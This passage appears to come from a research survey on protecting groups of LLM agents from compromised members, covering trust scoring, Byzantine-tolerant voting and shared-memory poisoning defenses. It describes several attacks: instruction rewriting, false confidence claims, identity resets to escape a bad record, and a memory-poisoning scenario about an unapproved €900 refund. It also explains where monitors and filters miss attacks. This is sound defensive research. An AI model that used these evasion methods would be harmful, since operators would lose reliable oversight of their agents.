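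A-Trust caught 77 to 90 percent of malicious messages and blocked 7 to 10 percent of messages on questions that groups without an attacker answered correctly. One attack rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors. When agents connected in a complete graph answered physics questions under this attack, the group's error rate was 68.3 percent without A-Trust and 47.9 percent with it. With no attack, the error rate was 39.6 percent without A-Trust and 42.6 percent with it. A-Trust therefore reduced the error that the attack added from about 29 percentage points to 5.

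Because the method does not compare agents with each other, it can also work when most of them are compromised. With three of four agents compromised, it caught 75 to 84 percent of malicious messages. Detectors based on similarity would probably flag the honest agent in that situation.

A-Trust is weakest at detecting factual errors. At the chosen threshold, its classifier for false statements wrongly flagged 33 percent of messages that contained none. Attention may show that a message is odd, but apparently it often can't show whether the message is true. When the classifier's result is uncertain, A-Trust therefore passes the message to a second model that can search the web.

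He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any that had more than 80 percent of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions put to the group. This policy removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. But the attackers in these tests misbehaved continually, and an agent that misbehaved only occasionally would stay below the limit.

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, train a small model to score messages by comparing good and bad answers to the same question. For each pair, training minimizes

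$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{good})-R(\text{bad})\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $\sigma$ again squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. The training data contained over 100,000 pairs, mostly from simulated attacks. Each protected agent runs its own copy of the scoring model, so there is no central monitor for an attacker to capture. However, every copy will tend to make the same mistakes.

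SentinelNet uses these scores to block senders permanently. In every round, each protected agent blocks the $k$ senders with the lowest scores. If no agent in the group is compromised, it still blocks $k$ honest ones.

SentinelNet's measured detection accuracy was 85.9 to 92.1 percent, although the abstract describes detection as near-perfect, and it wrongly flagged 8 to 13 percent of honest agents. After three rounds, groups answered 90 to 94 percent of questions correctly under the three kinds of attack that the model had seen in training. Under three new kinds, they answered 83 to 88 percent correctly, compared with 97 to 98 percent without an attack. The checks added only about 5 percent to the running time.

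### New identities and uneven skills

A record is only useful if it stays attached to the agent that earned it. In the worked example, the two compromised agents could rejoin under new names after the third question, start again at 0.50 each, and together outvote the honest agent. Newcomers start even higher in DynaTrust, which gives every agent full trust at first. Low starting scores would make a new name less valuable, but they would also give honest newcomers little influence, even though those newcomers may be the only agents with a skill the group needs.

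This matters most in groups that agents can join freely or that start new agents during their work. Yang and colleagues note that such groups must define how new and short-lived agents inherit trust. If a new agent inherits its creator's score, a trusted agent that turns bad can pass its influence to the agents it creates. If it inherits nothing, an agent can escape a bad record by creating a new agent. The fresh copy in DynaTrust starts with an empty memory, which helps if the memory was the cause. But if the fault lies in a tool or in the underlying model, the copy will have the same fault and a clean record. None of the experiments described here tested what happens when agents change identities.

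A single score also hides how an agent's skill varies by subject. Suppose one agent is right on 95 percent of chemistry questions and 40 percent of legal ones, while another is right on 60 percent of both. If half the test questions come from each subject, squaring each agent's overall accuracy gives the first a weight of 0.46 and the second 0.36. The first agent's answers then get more weight on legal questions, even though it is right less often on them.

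A designer could keep separate scores for each subject, but each score would need its own test questions. Even with ten questions, a score is only a rough estimate. An honest agent that is right 70 percent of the time will get between five and nine of them right on about 90 percent of such tests, so its weight could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.81. Dividing the ten questions among five subjects would leave two for each, making the estimates even rougher.

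### When nobody can mark the answers

A group of agents that writes a business plan may not learn for months, if ever, whether its advice was good. The owner can still test the agents on questions with known answers, but the questions must resemble the real work. Abedini and colleagues note that an attacker might interfere only with decisions that the questions do not cover. SentinelNet and A-Trust don't need correct answers during a run, but they were trained on labeled examples, which may not match a new task either.

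The remaining option is to let a model judge the answers. The research questions used by Ebrahimi and colleagues have no single right answer, so the feedback was a subjective judgment by GPT-4o mini. The same model also seems to have graded the final results, so some of the gains on these questions may reflect agreement with GPT-4o mini rather than better answers.

A judge can also blame the wrong agent. In one exchange from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the correct answer was B but the group chose C. The judge assigned 40 percent of the responsibility to an agent whose only recorded answer was B, and its score fell. It assigned 20 percent to an agent that had answered C throughout, and that agent kept the highest score in the group. Compromised agents may be able to mislead the judge as they mislead other agents, because it reads their arguments.

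The quality of the judge made a large difference. When LLaMA 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 agents on GSM8K fell by 54 percent. The weaker judge sometimes gave contribution scores for only two of the five agents. GPT-4o mini also failed as a judge on programming problems, where it often gave full marks to code that did not work. Groups with credibility scores solved 12 to 16 percent of these problems, while a single agent solved 32 percent before any discussion.

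Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that if a much stronger judge is available, giving it the task directly may be better. Credibility scores make more sense where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Programming should be such a case, because a computer can run the code against its tests. In these experiments, however, the judge received the tests as text and had to estimate whether the code would pass.

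## Voting and agreement rules that tolerate false answers

Unlike credibility weights, a vote requires no evidence about which agents were right in the past. It can outweigh a few false answers without anyone identifying the agents that gave them. The number of false answers it can outweigh depends largely on how similar the honest agents' mistakes are and on who counts the votes.

### A vote of seven

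Suppose seven agents answer a yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers, and each is right with probability 0.8. The majority is right if at least four agents are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{7-k}\approx 0.97$$

If an attacker controls two of the seven agents and has both give the wrong answer, the right answer needs four votes from the five honest agents. The chance of getting those votes is 74 percent, so the group is less accurate than a single honest agent. It is still more accurate than an agent picked at random from the seven, which would be right 57 percent of the time.

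These figures assume that honest agents make mistakes independently. If the honest agents all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 percent of the time with or without the attackers, because the five honest agents always outvote the two attackers.

| Honest agents' mistakes | Seven honest agents | Five honest agents and two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 97% | 74% |
| Identical | 80% | 80% |

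Yes-or-no questions help the attacker because every honest mistake adds a vote for the attacker's answer. On an open question, honest mistakes may be spread across many wrong answers. If they all differ from each other and from the attacker's answer, three correct votes beat the attacker's two, and at least three of the five honest agents answer correctly 94 percent of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can win this way even when most agents are wrong.

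### Agents that make the same mistakes

Real agents fall somewhere between independent and identical. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one agent being right and another being right, then $N$ voters are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven agents are worth 1.75 independent agents, and no number of agents is worth more than two. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the variance of the share of correct votes, which does not shrink to zero as the group grows.

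The measured correlations between models' errors are high enough to remove most of the benefit of voting. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama were each right about 82 percent of the time. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would be right about 91 percent of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right only 82.9 percent of the time. The correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The study suggests that the models often failed together because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

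Models can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

Choosing different models helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers than groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, but on that benchmark the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more among accurate models and among models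 from the same developer, so picking the most accurate models may reduce diversity. Agents running the same model are probably also vulnerable to the same injected instruction, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several.

### Why fewer than a third

In the vote of seven, a trustworthy party counted the votes. Without one, a compromised agent can tell one member that it votes yes and another that it votes no. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that loyal members who can exchange only unsigned messages can reach agreement if and only if they make up more than two thirds of the group.

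Unforgeable signatures remove this limit if every message arrives within a known time, because they let a member prove what another member told it. The limit returns when messages may be delayed for an unknown time. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires at least $3f+1$ agents to tolerate $f$ Byzantine ones, even though its agents sign everything.

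Suppose two of seven agents are compromised. Both may stay silent, so the group cannot wait for more than five signatures before it accepts an answer. Any two sets of five agents out of seven share at least three members. At least one of these is honest and will not sign two different answers, so the group cannot accept both. With only six agents, the group could wait for no more than four signatures. Two sets of four may share only the two compromised agents, which can sign both answers. Two honest agents could then accept one answer while the other two accept a different one.

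A trusted program that collects one answer from each agent and publishes the result avoids this problem. The one-third limit therefore applies to groups without a trusted center. With such a program, if the honest agents all give the same answer, that answer wins whenever they make up more than half of the group.

### Agreement on a false answer

The one-third condition guarantees that honest agents accept the same value, but not that the value is true. If all five honest agents in a group of seven give the same false answer, the protocol will certify it even when it works correctly.

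Xu, Ounis and colleagues found a failure in their own protocol, in which agents judge whether the evidence supports a claim. Eight honest agents split five to three in favor of "insufficient". Two compromised agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-break rule favored "support". That answer had the five signatures the protocol required, so the group certified it even though most honest agents had voted "insufficient". The fix requires the winning answer to lead by at least one vote.

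A stricter rule accepts an answer only if it leads by more than $f$ votes. Such an answer would still lead without the votes of $f$ compromised agents, so more honest agents chose it than any other answer. In the vote of seven with two attackers and independent honest agents, this rule requires a lead of at least three. The group then gives a wrong answer 6 percent of the time instead of 26 percent, but it gives the right answer only 33 percent of the time and reaches no decision in the remaining 61 percent. The rule may be worth using before an irreversible payment but not for ordinary questions.

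Free text is harder to agree on than a yes or no, because honest agents word the same conclusion in different ways. Xu, Ounis and colleagues tried to certify the agents' reasons as well as their verdicts by requiring the reasons' embeddings to be close together. Honest agents' reasons varied so much that 90 percent of the more carefully written false reasons fell within the permitted distance. Requiring a stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents twenty-fold, so designers who want agents to agree on reasons should first restrict how the agents write them.

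Language-model agents are bad at running an agreement procedure by themselves. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number when no agent had a stake in which one they chose. The groups did not agree reliably even without an attacker, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions rather than agreement on a corrupted value. It therefore seems better to have the agents supply answers and ordinary software count them.

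### Weighting votes by confidence

An unweighted vote counts confident agents and guessing agents equally. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, which gives confident agents more influence. Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT tolerates six bad agents out of seven, while the classical limit is two.

The rule has two steps. First, each agent adopts the answer of a neighbor that is more confident than itself. Then the group chooses the answer $r$ with the highest average confidence among the agents $\mathcal{A}_r$ that support it:

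$$\arg\max_r\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_r|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}_r} C_i$$

The number of supporters only breaks ties. The confidence $C_i$ comes either from asking the agent to state it or from a small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, that reads the model's internal activations.

With the classifier and a complete graph, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.3 to 100 percent on both mathematics and safety questions. But the six "Byzantine" agents ran on a weaker model, Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, and answered as well as they could rather than attacking. Each set had only ten questions, picked because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones wrong. The starting figure of 14.3 percent is one in seven, the share expected if the strong agent is always right and the six weak ones never are. The experiment is therefore a useful test of whether internal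 activations can identify the one competent agent in a group, but it provides little evidence about agents that lie.

Stated confidence worked less well. On the safety questions in a complete graph, it raised the share of right answers only from 26 to 30 percent. On the mathematics questions, the share rose from 70 to 90 percent, but the starting share of 70 percent means the supposedly Byzantine agents were right at least 65 percent of the time.

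A real attacker can report any confidence level. Suppose six honest agents are 90 percent confident in the right answer and one compromised agent reports complete confidence in a wrong one. In a complete graph, the rule makes all six honest agents adopt the wrong answer in the first step, even though a simple majority vote would have chosen the right one.

### Scoring answers without a leader

In other protocols, a leader agent proposes an answer, and the rest accept or reject it. A compromised leader can waste a round with a bad proposal, and the group may accept a mediocre answer even when another member has a better one. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, which has no leader. Worker agents answer the question separately, and a second set of agents, the evaluators, scores every answer.

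Each evaluator $j$ gives answer $i$ a list $A_i^j$ of five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their lists, and each one calculates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

$$s_i=\arg\min_{z}\sum_{j}\lVert z-A_i^j\rVert$$

When the scores are single numbers, the combined score is their median, which a few extreme scores move much less than they would move an average. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

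In one example, eight honest evaluators each gave the best answer a total of between 66 and 100 points, and a dishonest one gave it 0. DecentLLMs combined these scores using the geometric median, which gave 88.2, while a plain average would have given 78.9. It still chose this answer with six dishonest evaluators and eight honest ones, but with seven dishonest evaluators it chose the attacker's answer, even though the honest ones were still in the majority. Applied to the printed scores, a plain average would have failed at six, so the geometric median tolerated only one more dishonest evaluator. The average does fairly well here because each evaluator's score must be between 0 and 100.

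The honest evaluators also made mistakes, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6. A robust median limits the influence of dishonest scores but cannot correct a misjudgment that most honest evaluators share.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. The comparison is weak because Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems on the questions. They assumed that the leader proposed an answer ranked about a third or halfway down the list and that the group accepted it. The results therefore mainly show that the highest-scored answer tends to be better than one from the middle. The time advantage follows more directly from the design, because agreement took about 221 seconds however many agents were bad, whereas a leader-based group in the worst case has to start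 again after each bad leader.

### Self-Anchored Consensus step by step

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let every agent do its own scoring, so that no agent can raise its influence by reporting high confidence. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), adapts a filter that LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, developed for networks with misbehaving members. Each agent first answers the question alone and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. It then repeats four steps for $T$ rounds:

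1. It sends its current answer to its neighbors and receives theirs.
2. It solves the problem again and rates each neighbor's answer by comparison.
3. Among the neighbors it rated below its own answer, it drops the lowest, up to a fixed number $F$.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their ratings and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Suppose $F$ is two, an agent rates its own answer 0.7, and it rates five neighbors 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Three of the neighbors' ratings are below 0.7, so the agent drops the two lowest-rated neighbors, at 0.2 and 0.4, and reads the other three. These ratings start afresh with each question, unlike the credibility scores built up over many tasks.

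Lee and colleagues tested SAC against CP-WBFT in groups of seven. In most tests, four agents ran on a strong model, two ran on a weak one, and the seventh was an attacker that sent an unrelated answer and claimed full confidence. On the HMMT-25 mathematics problems, there were four strong agents and three attackers. The table shows the results for complete graphs, with accuracy averaged over all seven agents, including attackers.

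| Questions | Strong model | Rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy after six rounds | Majority right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | CP-WBFT | 69.0 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| Commonsense | GPT-5 | SAC | 69.5 | 69.5 | 83.3 |
| MATH | GPT-4o mini | CP-WBFT | 52.7 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| MATH | GPT-4o mini | SAC | 53.7 | 54.1 | 80.0 |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | CP-WBFT | 57.1 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
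| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | SAC | 57.1 | 53.3 | 93.3 |

CP-WBFT collapsed because the attacker persuaded the honest agents by falsely claiming to be confident. SAC mostly kept the honest agents at their starting level. On MATH, the weak agents improved from 26 to 34 percent, while the strong ones fell from 81 to 78 percent. The commonsense test had only 30 questions, but the difference between the two rules is much too large to be due to chance.

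Whether SAC does better than a plain vote is less clear. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents had the right answer to every problem before they exchanged any messages. Four of seven is a majority, so a vote at that point would have been right every time, while SAC ended at 93.3 percent. The vote would also have needed far fewer model calls. With $n$ agents and $T$ rounds, SAC needs $n(1+2T)$ calls, one per agent for the first answer and two per agent in each round. For seven agents and six rounds this is 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote. SAC is more useful when there is no trusted party to count the votes or when each agent needs a good answer of its own.

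### Which graphs the filter needs

Filtering can do harm if the communication graph is too sparse, because an agent may drop the only neighbor that would have corrected it. Lee and colleagues use two definitions from LeBlanc and colleagues to specify how many links are enough.

A set of bad agents is $F$-local if every agent outside the set has at most $F$ neighbors in it. In a complete graph, this means there are at most $F$ bad agents. In a large sparse graph, the total can exceed $F$ if the bad agents are spread out enough that no good agent has more than $F$ of them as neighbors.

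A graph is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with $r$ or more neighbors outside its own group. Suppose eight agents form two teams of four, and each agent exchanges messages with its three teammates and one member of the other team. Each agent has four neighbors, but the graph is only 1-robust because no agent has more than one neighbor on the other team. If every agent may ignore one neighbor, they could all ignore their contact on the other team, and the two teams could keep different answers indefinitely.

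SAC therefore requires an $(F+1)$-robust graph. In such a graph, whenever the agents split into two camps, at least one agent still hears from outside its camp after dropping $F$ neighbors. A complete graph of seven agents is 4-robust, because the smaller of two separate groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbors outside the group. It can support $F=3$, the value used in the tests. Chains and stars are only 1-robust, so they support only $F=0$, which means agents cannot drop any neighbors.

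### What the guarantee covers

Lee and colleagues state that in such a graph, with an $F$-local set of bad agents, any neighbor that survives an agent's filter has at least as high a rating as the lowest-rated reliable agent. This holds when the filtering agent is reliable. If that agent keeps a bad neighbor rated below its own answer, it must have dropped $F$ others with ratings no higher. At most $F$ of its neighbors are bad, including the one it kept, so at least one of those it dropped was reliable.

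The statement can fail for a weak agent. Suppose such an agent rates its own answer 0.1, one bad neighbor 0.2 and all its reliable neighbors 0.9. The filter considers removing only neighbors rated below 0.1, so the bad neighbor stays, even though its rating is far below those of the reliable neighbors. The filter removes the lowest-rated neighbors only if they are rated below the agent's own answer, but the proof assumes it always removes them.

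In this example the harm is probably small, because the agent also sees the answers rated 0.9 and is instructed to prefer them. Always dropping the $F$ lowest-rated neighbors would fix this as long as the agent has at most $F$ bad neighbors, but a group without bad agents would then lose useful answers in every round.

Even where the guarantee holds, it limits only ratings, so an agent can still accept a wrong answer. If it finds a falsehood convincing, it may rate it 0.95 and the correct answers 0.9, and it will then keep the falsehood. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent can also rate correct neighbors below its own wrong answer and drop them. Their attacker's message was easy to rate because it answered a different question. A plausible wrong answer to the question the agents were asked would be a harder test.

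### Correcting an answer while agents write it

All these rules have trouble when most members are compromised, and for a vote on final answers the problem has no solution. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any rule that treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B. The rule should choose A if the two are compromised and B if the three are. The votes are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the votes can be right more than half the time in the first case and at least half the time in the second.

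The agents' reasoning contains more information than their votes. In the method of Liu and colleagues, five agents take turns extending one shared answer, each adding up to 100 tokens at a time. An honest agent can insert a correction that all later agents read before the group settles on a conclusion. The group produces five such answers and then votes on them.

For this to work, the honest turns must do more good than the compromised turns do harm. With two honest agents and three compromised ones, the answer improves on average if

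$$2R_H>3D_C$$

where $R_H$ is the least improvement to expect from an honest turn and $D_C$ the most damage to expect from a compromised one. In a test on 32 mathematics questions, a model without the attacker's instructions judged after each turn how strongly the text favored the right answer over the attacker's. On a logarithmic scale, honest turns raised this measure by 0.35 on average and compromised turns lowered it by 0.05. The two honest turns therefore outweighed the three compromised ones, although only 57 percent of full cycles improved the answer.

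The main tests used five models and six sets of problems in mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects. The compromised agents' prompts either suggested a particular wrong answer or commanded them to give it. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary vote.

| Compromised agents out of five | Wrong answer suggested | Wrong answer commanded |
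|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

With three agents compromised, which made them the majority, taking turns raised average accuracy from 13 to 42 percent. With two compromised, an ordinary vote was clearly better, because taking turns let the compromised minority write part of every answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, taking turns lowered accuracy on simple logic problems from 99 to 61 percent. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend taking turns where a compromised majority is plausible and an ordinary vote elsewhere.

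Ordinary debate gave much less protection. When the wrong answer was only a suggestion, two rounds of debate followed by a vote scored 4.0 points higher than a plain vote against a compromised majority, but 5.2 points lower against a compromised minority. Exchanging complete answers lets honest agents object, but only after the compromised agents have made a full case for the wrong answer.

Taking turns adds little delay. In a test on a system that reused earlier computations, it required roughly five times as many requests as a vote but took only about 10 percent longer. It is less certain how well taking turns would work against other attackers. The compromised agents tested were ordinary models with one misleading instruction, and they often continued sound reasoning that an honest agent had begun. An agent whose output an attacker writes directly does not have this tendency, so $D_C$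 could be much larger.

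## Protecting memory that agents share

Many groups of agents store what they learn so that other agents can use it in later tasks. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), early groups gave each agent its own memory and shared knowledge through messages, which caused repetition and left each agent with only part of the context. Later systems added a common store, such as a shared document or a searchable database. Without access rules, a compromised agent can use this store to reach agents it has no link to in the communication graph.

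### One entry, two agents and two sessions

An entry in shared memory goes through four stages. An agent writes it, and the store keeps it. When an agent later starts a task, the system retrieves the entries that best match the task and adds them to the agent's prompt. The agent then reuses them in its work and may write new entries based on them.

Suppose a shop has a support agent and a refund agent that share a memory but never exchange messages. On Monday, the support agent reads an attacker's email saying that refunds above €500 no longer need a manager's approval. At the end of the session, the agent saves a summary that includes this rule. On Tuesday, the operator notices that the support agent is behaving oddly and isolates it. On Thursday, a customer asks for a €900 refund. The refund agent searches the memory, finds the rule and pays without asking a manager. It then saves a note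 that it handled a large refund without approval and that this went well.

Isolating the support agent did not help, because the entry was already in the store. A detector that examines messages between agents would have found nothing, since the two agents exchanged none. A second entry, which an honest agent wrote about a real event, now supports the false rule. If the operator deletes only Monday's entry, Thursday's entry can still mislead other agents.

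### How false entries get in

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways an agent comes to write a memory entry. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or a standing rule from its developer to save whatever seems useful. It may also condense a long conversation, as the support agent did, or turn a completed task into a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the model itself decides what to save, so it may save a false statement that looks worth keeping.

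The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on two assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, each a single agent running on GPT-OSS-120B. The attacker's content got into OpenClaw's memory in 34 percent of cases and into HERMES's in 67 percent. Of these entries, 17 percent in OpenClaw and 65 percent in HERMES influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by changing when an agent saves and loads entries, though the agent may then remember fewer useful things.

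Filters for injected instructions give only partial protection. PromptArmor, the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84 percent of attacks with recognizable signs, such as commands or repetition, but only 43 percent of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Three of the filters were adapted to memory attacks, but each still caught less than 62 percent overall.

### Entries that do harm only later

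An entry can also pass a check because it is harmless when the agent writes it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,227 cases at three levels. At the first level, a single entry is harmful by itself, for example because it gives the attacker's address for a company server. At the second, several entries mislead the agent only in combination. One might mention a new server, another its speed and a third its address. At the third, an entry, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on month-end financial reports, has no effect until a particular task triggers it.

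The table shows how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models, and how often it answered correctly without an attack. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Harmful by itself | Harmful in combination | Harmful when triggered | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
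| Weighting sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Several defenses combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when an entry is written inherently tend to miss attacks at the second and third levels. The consistency check was clearly weaker at these levels, but it still prevented nearly two thirds of the triggered attacks, so many of those entries evidently looked suspicious when written. Weighting sources at retrieval hardly affected single harmful entries but stopped two thirds of the combinations, probably because a combination fails if any part is missing.

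Tool outputs and messages from other agents corrupted the agent's behavior more often than the user's input did. This suggests that memory is more exposed in a group, although these tests examined one agent's memory at a time.

### What the memory already holds

Many attack tests start with an empty memory, which makes the attack easier. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues studied an agent that looks up health records and has one memory for all hospital staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent save an instruction to look up one patient under another patient's number. With an empty memory, this worked 62 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. With six honest entries in the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to 7 percent and zero.

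The agent retrieved the three entries whose wording was closest to the question, most of which were legitimate. When it retrieved ten entries, the attack succeeded 38 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent with Llama.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in real hospital systems, which hold millions of records. But the agent reads only the few entries closest to the question, so the total number matters less than how many honest entries match closely, and a newly admitted patient may have none. The experiment also used only one pair of patients and one question, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

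### MAPLE-Guard's four checks

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, check an entry at each stage of its life. The system records who wrote the entry, where its content came from, which earlier entries it draws on and who may read it. From this record and the text, it calculates a risk score

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k$$

where each signal $r_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Provenance has a weight of 0.24, and signs that the entry has passed between agents or come from a tool have 0.20. Most of the rest depends on wording, such as claims that the content is verified or phrases that prescribe an answer. The score comes from fixed rules, so it requires no calls to a language model.

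1. When an agent writes an entry, MAPLE-Guard rejects it if it contains passwords or other secrets. It quarantines risky entries, which means that it keeps them but no agent can retrieve them, and it puts a warning in front of doubtful ones.
2. At retrieval, it ranks the entries by relevance, trust and past usefulness, and blocks those with a risk score of 0.48 or more.
3. When an agent wants to promote an entry from its private memory to the shared one, the limit is stricter, at 0.34. The system also refuses entries from external sources and entries with low trust.
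4. Before another agent reuses a shared entry, the system checks that this agent may read it and that the entry is still active. It does not calculate the risk again.

Suppose the support agent writes an entry containing the false refund rule, taken from an external email and described as verified. The entry's provenance signal is 0.85, and its signal for claims about itself is 0.32. With typical values for the other signals, its total risk is about 0.3, below the 0.50 at which the total can lead to quarantine. A separate rule would still quarantine the entry because it combines a doubtful source with a claim to be verified. Without that claim, the agent could keep the entry in its private memory, but the promotion check would keep it out of shared memory because of its source, so the refund agent would never see it. The check would also block a genuine policy change that arrived by email,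 so someone would have to enter such changes by another route.

MAPLE-Guard also learns from results. After task $n$, it updates the usefulness $\rho$ of every entry the agents used:

$$\rho_{n+1}=0.8\,\rho_n+0.2\,R_n$$

where $R_n$ is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. An entry that starts at 0.65 falls to 0.32 after one failed task, 0.06 after two and −0.16 after three. All entries used in a task receive the same update, so a true entry loses value when the agents fail for some other reason.

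### How well MAPLE-Guard worked

Most tests used groups of eight agents, three of them attackers, and measured results after three rounds. Xiong and colleagues report two figures. MDSR@3 is the share of tasks in which at least half of the honest agents, or more than half in some tests, answered correctly. RDA@3 is the share of all honest agents' answers that were wrong and came from an agent that had retrieved a poisoned entry. If three of the five honest agents answer a task correctly and the other two answer wrongly after retrieving poisoned entries, the task counts as a success under MDSR@3, but RDA@3 for that task is 40 percent. Neither figure measures whether the agents gave the specific answer the attacker wanted.

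The next table compares MAPLE-Guard with PIGuard, which detects injected instructions and was applied here only to retrieved entries. LongMemEval contains questions about long past conversations, AppWorld tests how agents choose actions in simulated apps, and the tool attacks again come from InjecAgent.

| Model and test | MDSR@3, no defense | MDSR@3, PIGuard | MDSR@3, MAPLE-Guard | RDA@3, no defense | RDA@3, PIGuard | RDA@3, MAPLE-Guard |
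|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, LongMemEval | 54.0 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5, AppWorld | 42.5 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 34.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5, InjecAgent | 79.8 | 95.6 | 98.3 | 20.6 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4, LongMemEval | 38.2 | 55.4 | 42.3 | 67.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4, AppWorld | 24.1 | 24.8 | 95.3 | 68.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4, InjecAgent | 14.8 | 60.5 | 33.3 | 84.4 | 32.3 | 56.1 |

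MAPLE-Guard had the lower RDA@3 in five of the six rows, but PIGuard had the higher MDSR@3 in three. Using both gave the Gemma group an MDSR@3 of 69.6 percent on LongMemEval, better than with either alone.

The paper also reports large gains for Qwen3.5 on MMLU, but these figures need checking. Five of the other defenses have identical scores in fixed layouts and random graphs, although the undefended group scored 46.7 percent in one setting and 82.7 percent in the other. One set of scores may have been copied by mistake.

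MAPLE-Guard's success with Gemma on AppWorld probably comes from more than blocking poisoned entries. PIGuard also brought RDA@3 close to zero there, but its group completed only a quarter of the tasks, perhaps because it blocked useful entries too. MAPLE-Guard also had the advantage of feedback after each task on whether the answer matched the reference answer. In a separate AppWorld experiment, removing this feedback lowered MDSR@3 from 88.4 to 67.7 percent. In random graphs, the Gemma group with MAPLE-Guard did better under attack (93.0 percent) than in another test without an attack (80.4 percent). An operator without reference answers should therefore expect smaller gains.

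The evidence for checking entries at several stages is better. In the same AppWorld experiment, a version that acted only at retrieval, with the same risk score, records and feedback, had an MDSR@3 of 65.0 percent and an RDA@3 of 21.6 percent, compared with 88.4 and 0.1 percent for the full system. On LongMemEval, removing the promotion check weakened the defense most, raising RDA@3 from 0.9 to 14.5 percent. A check at promotion should matter most because an entry can reach many agents once it is in the shared memory.

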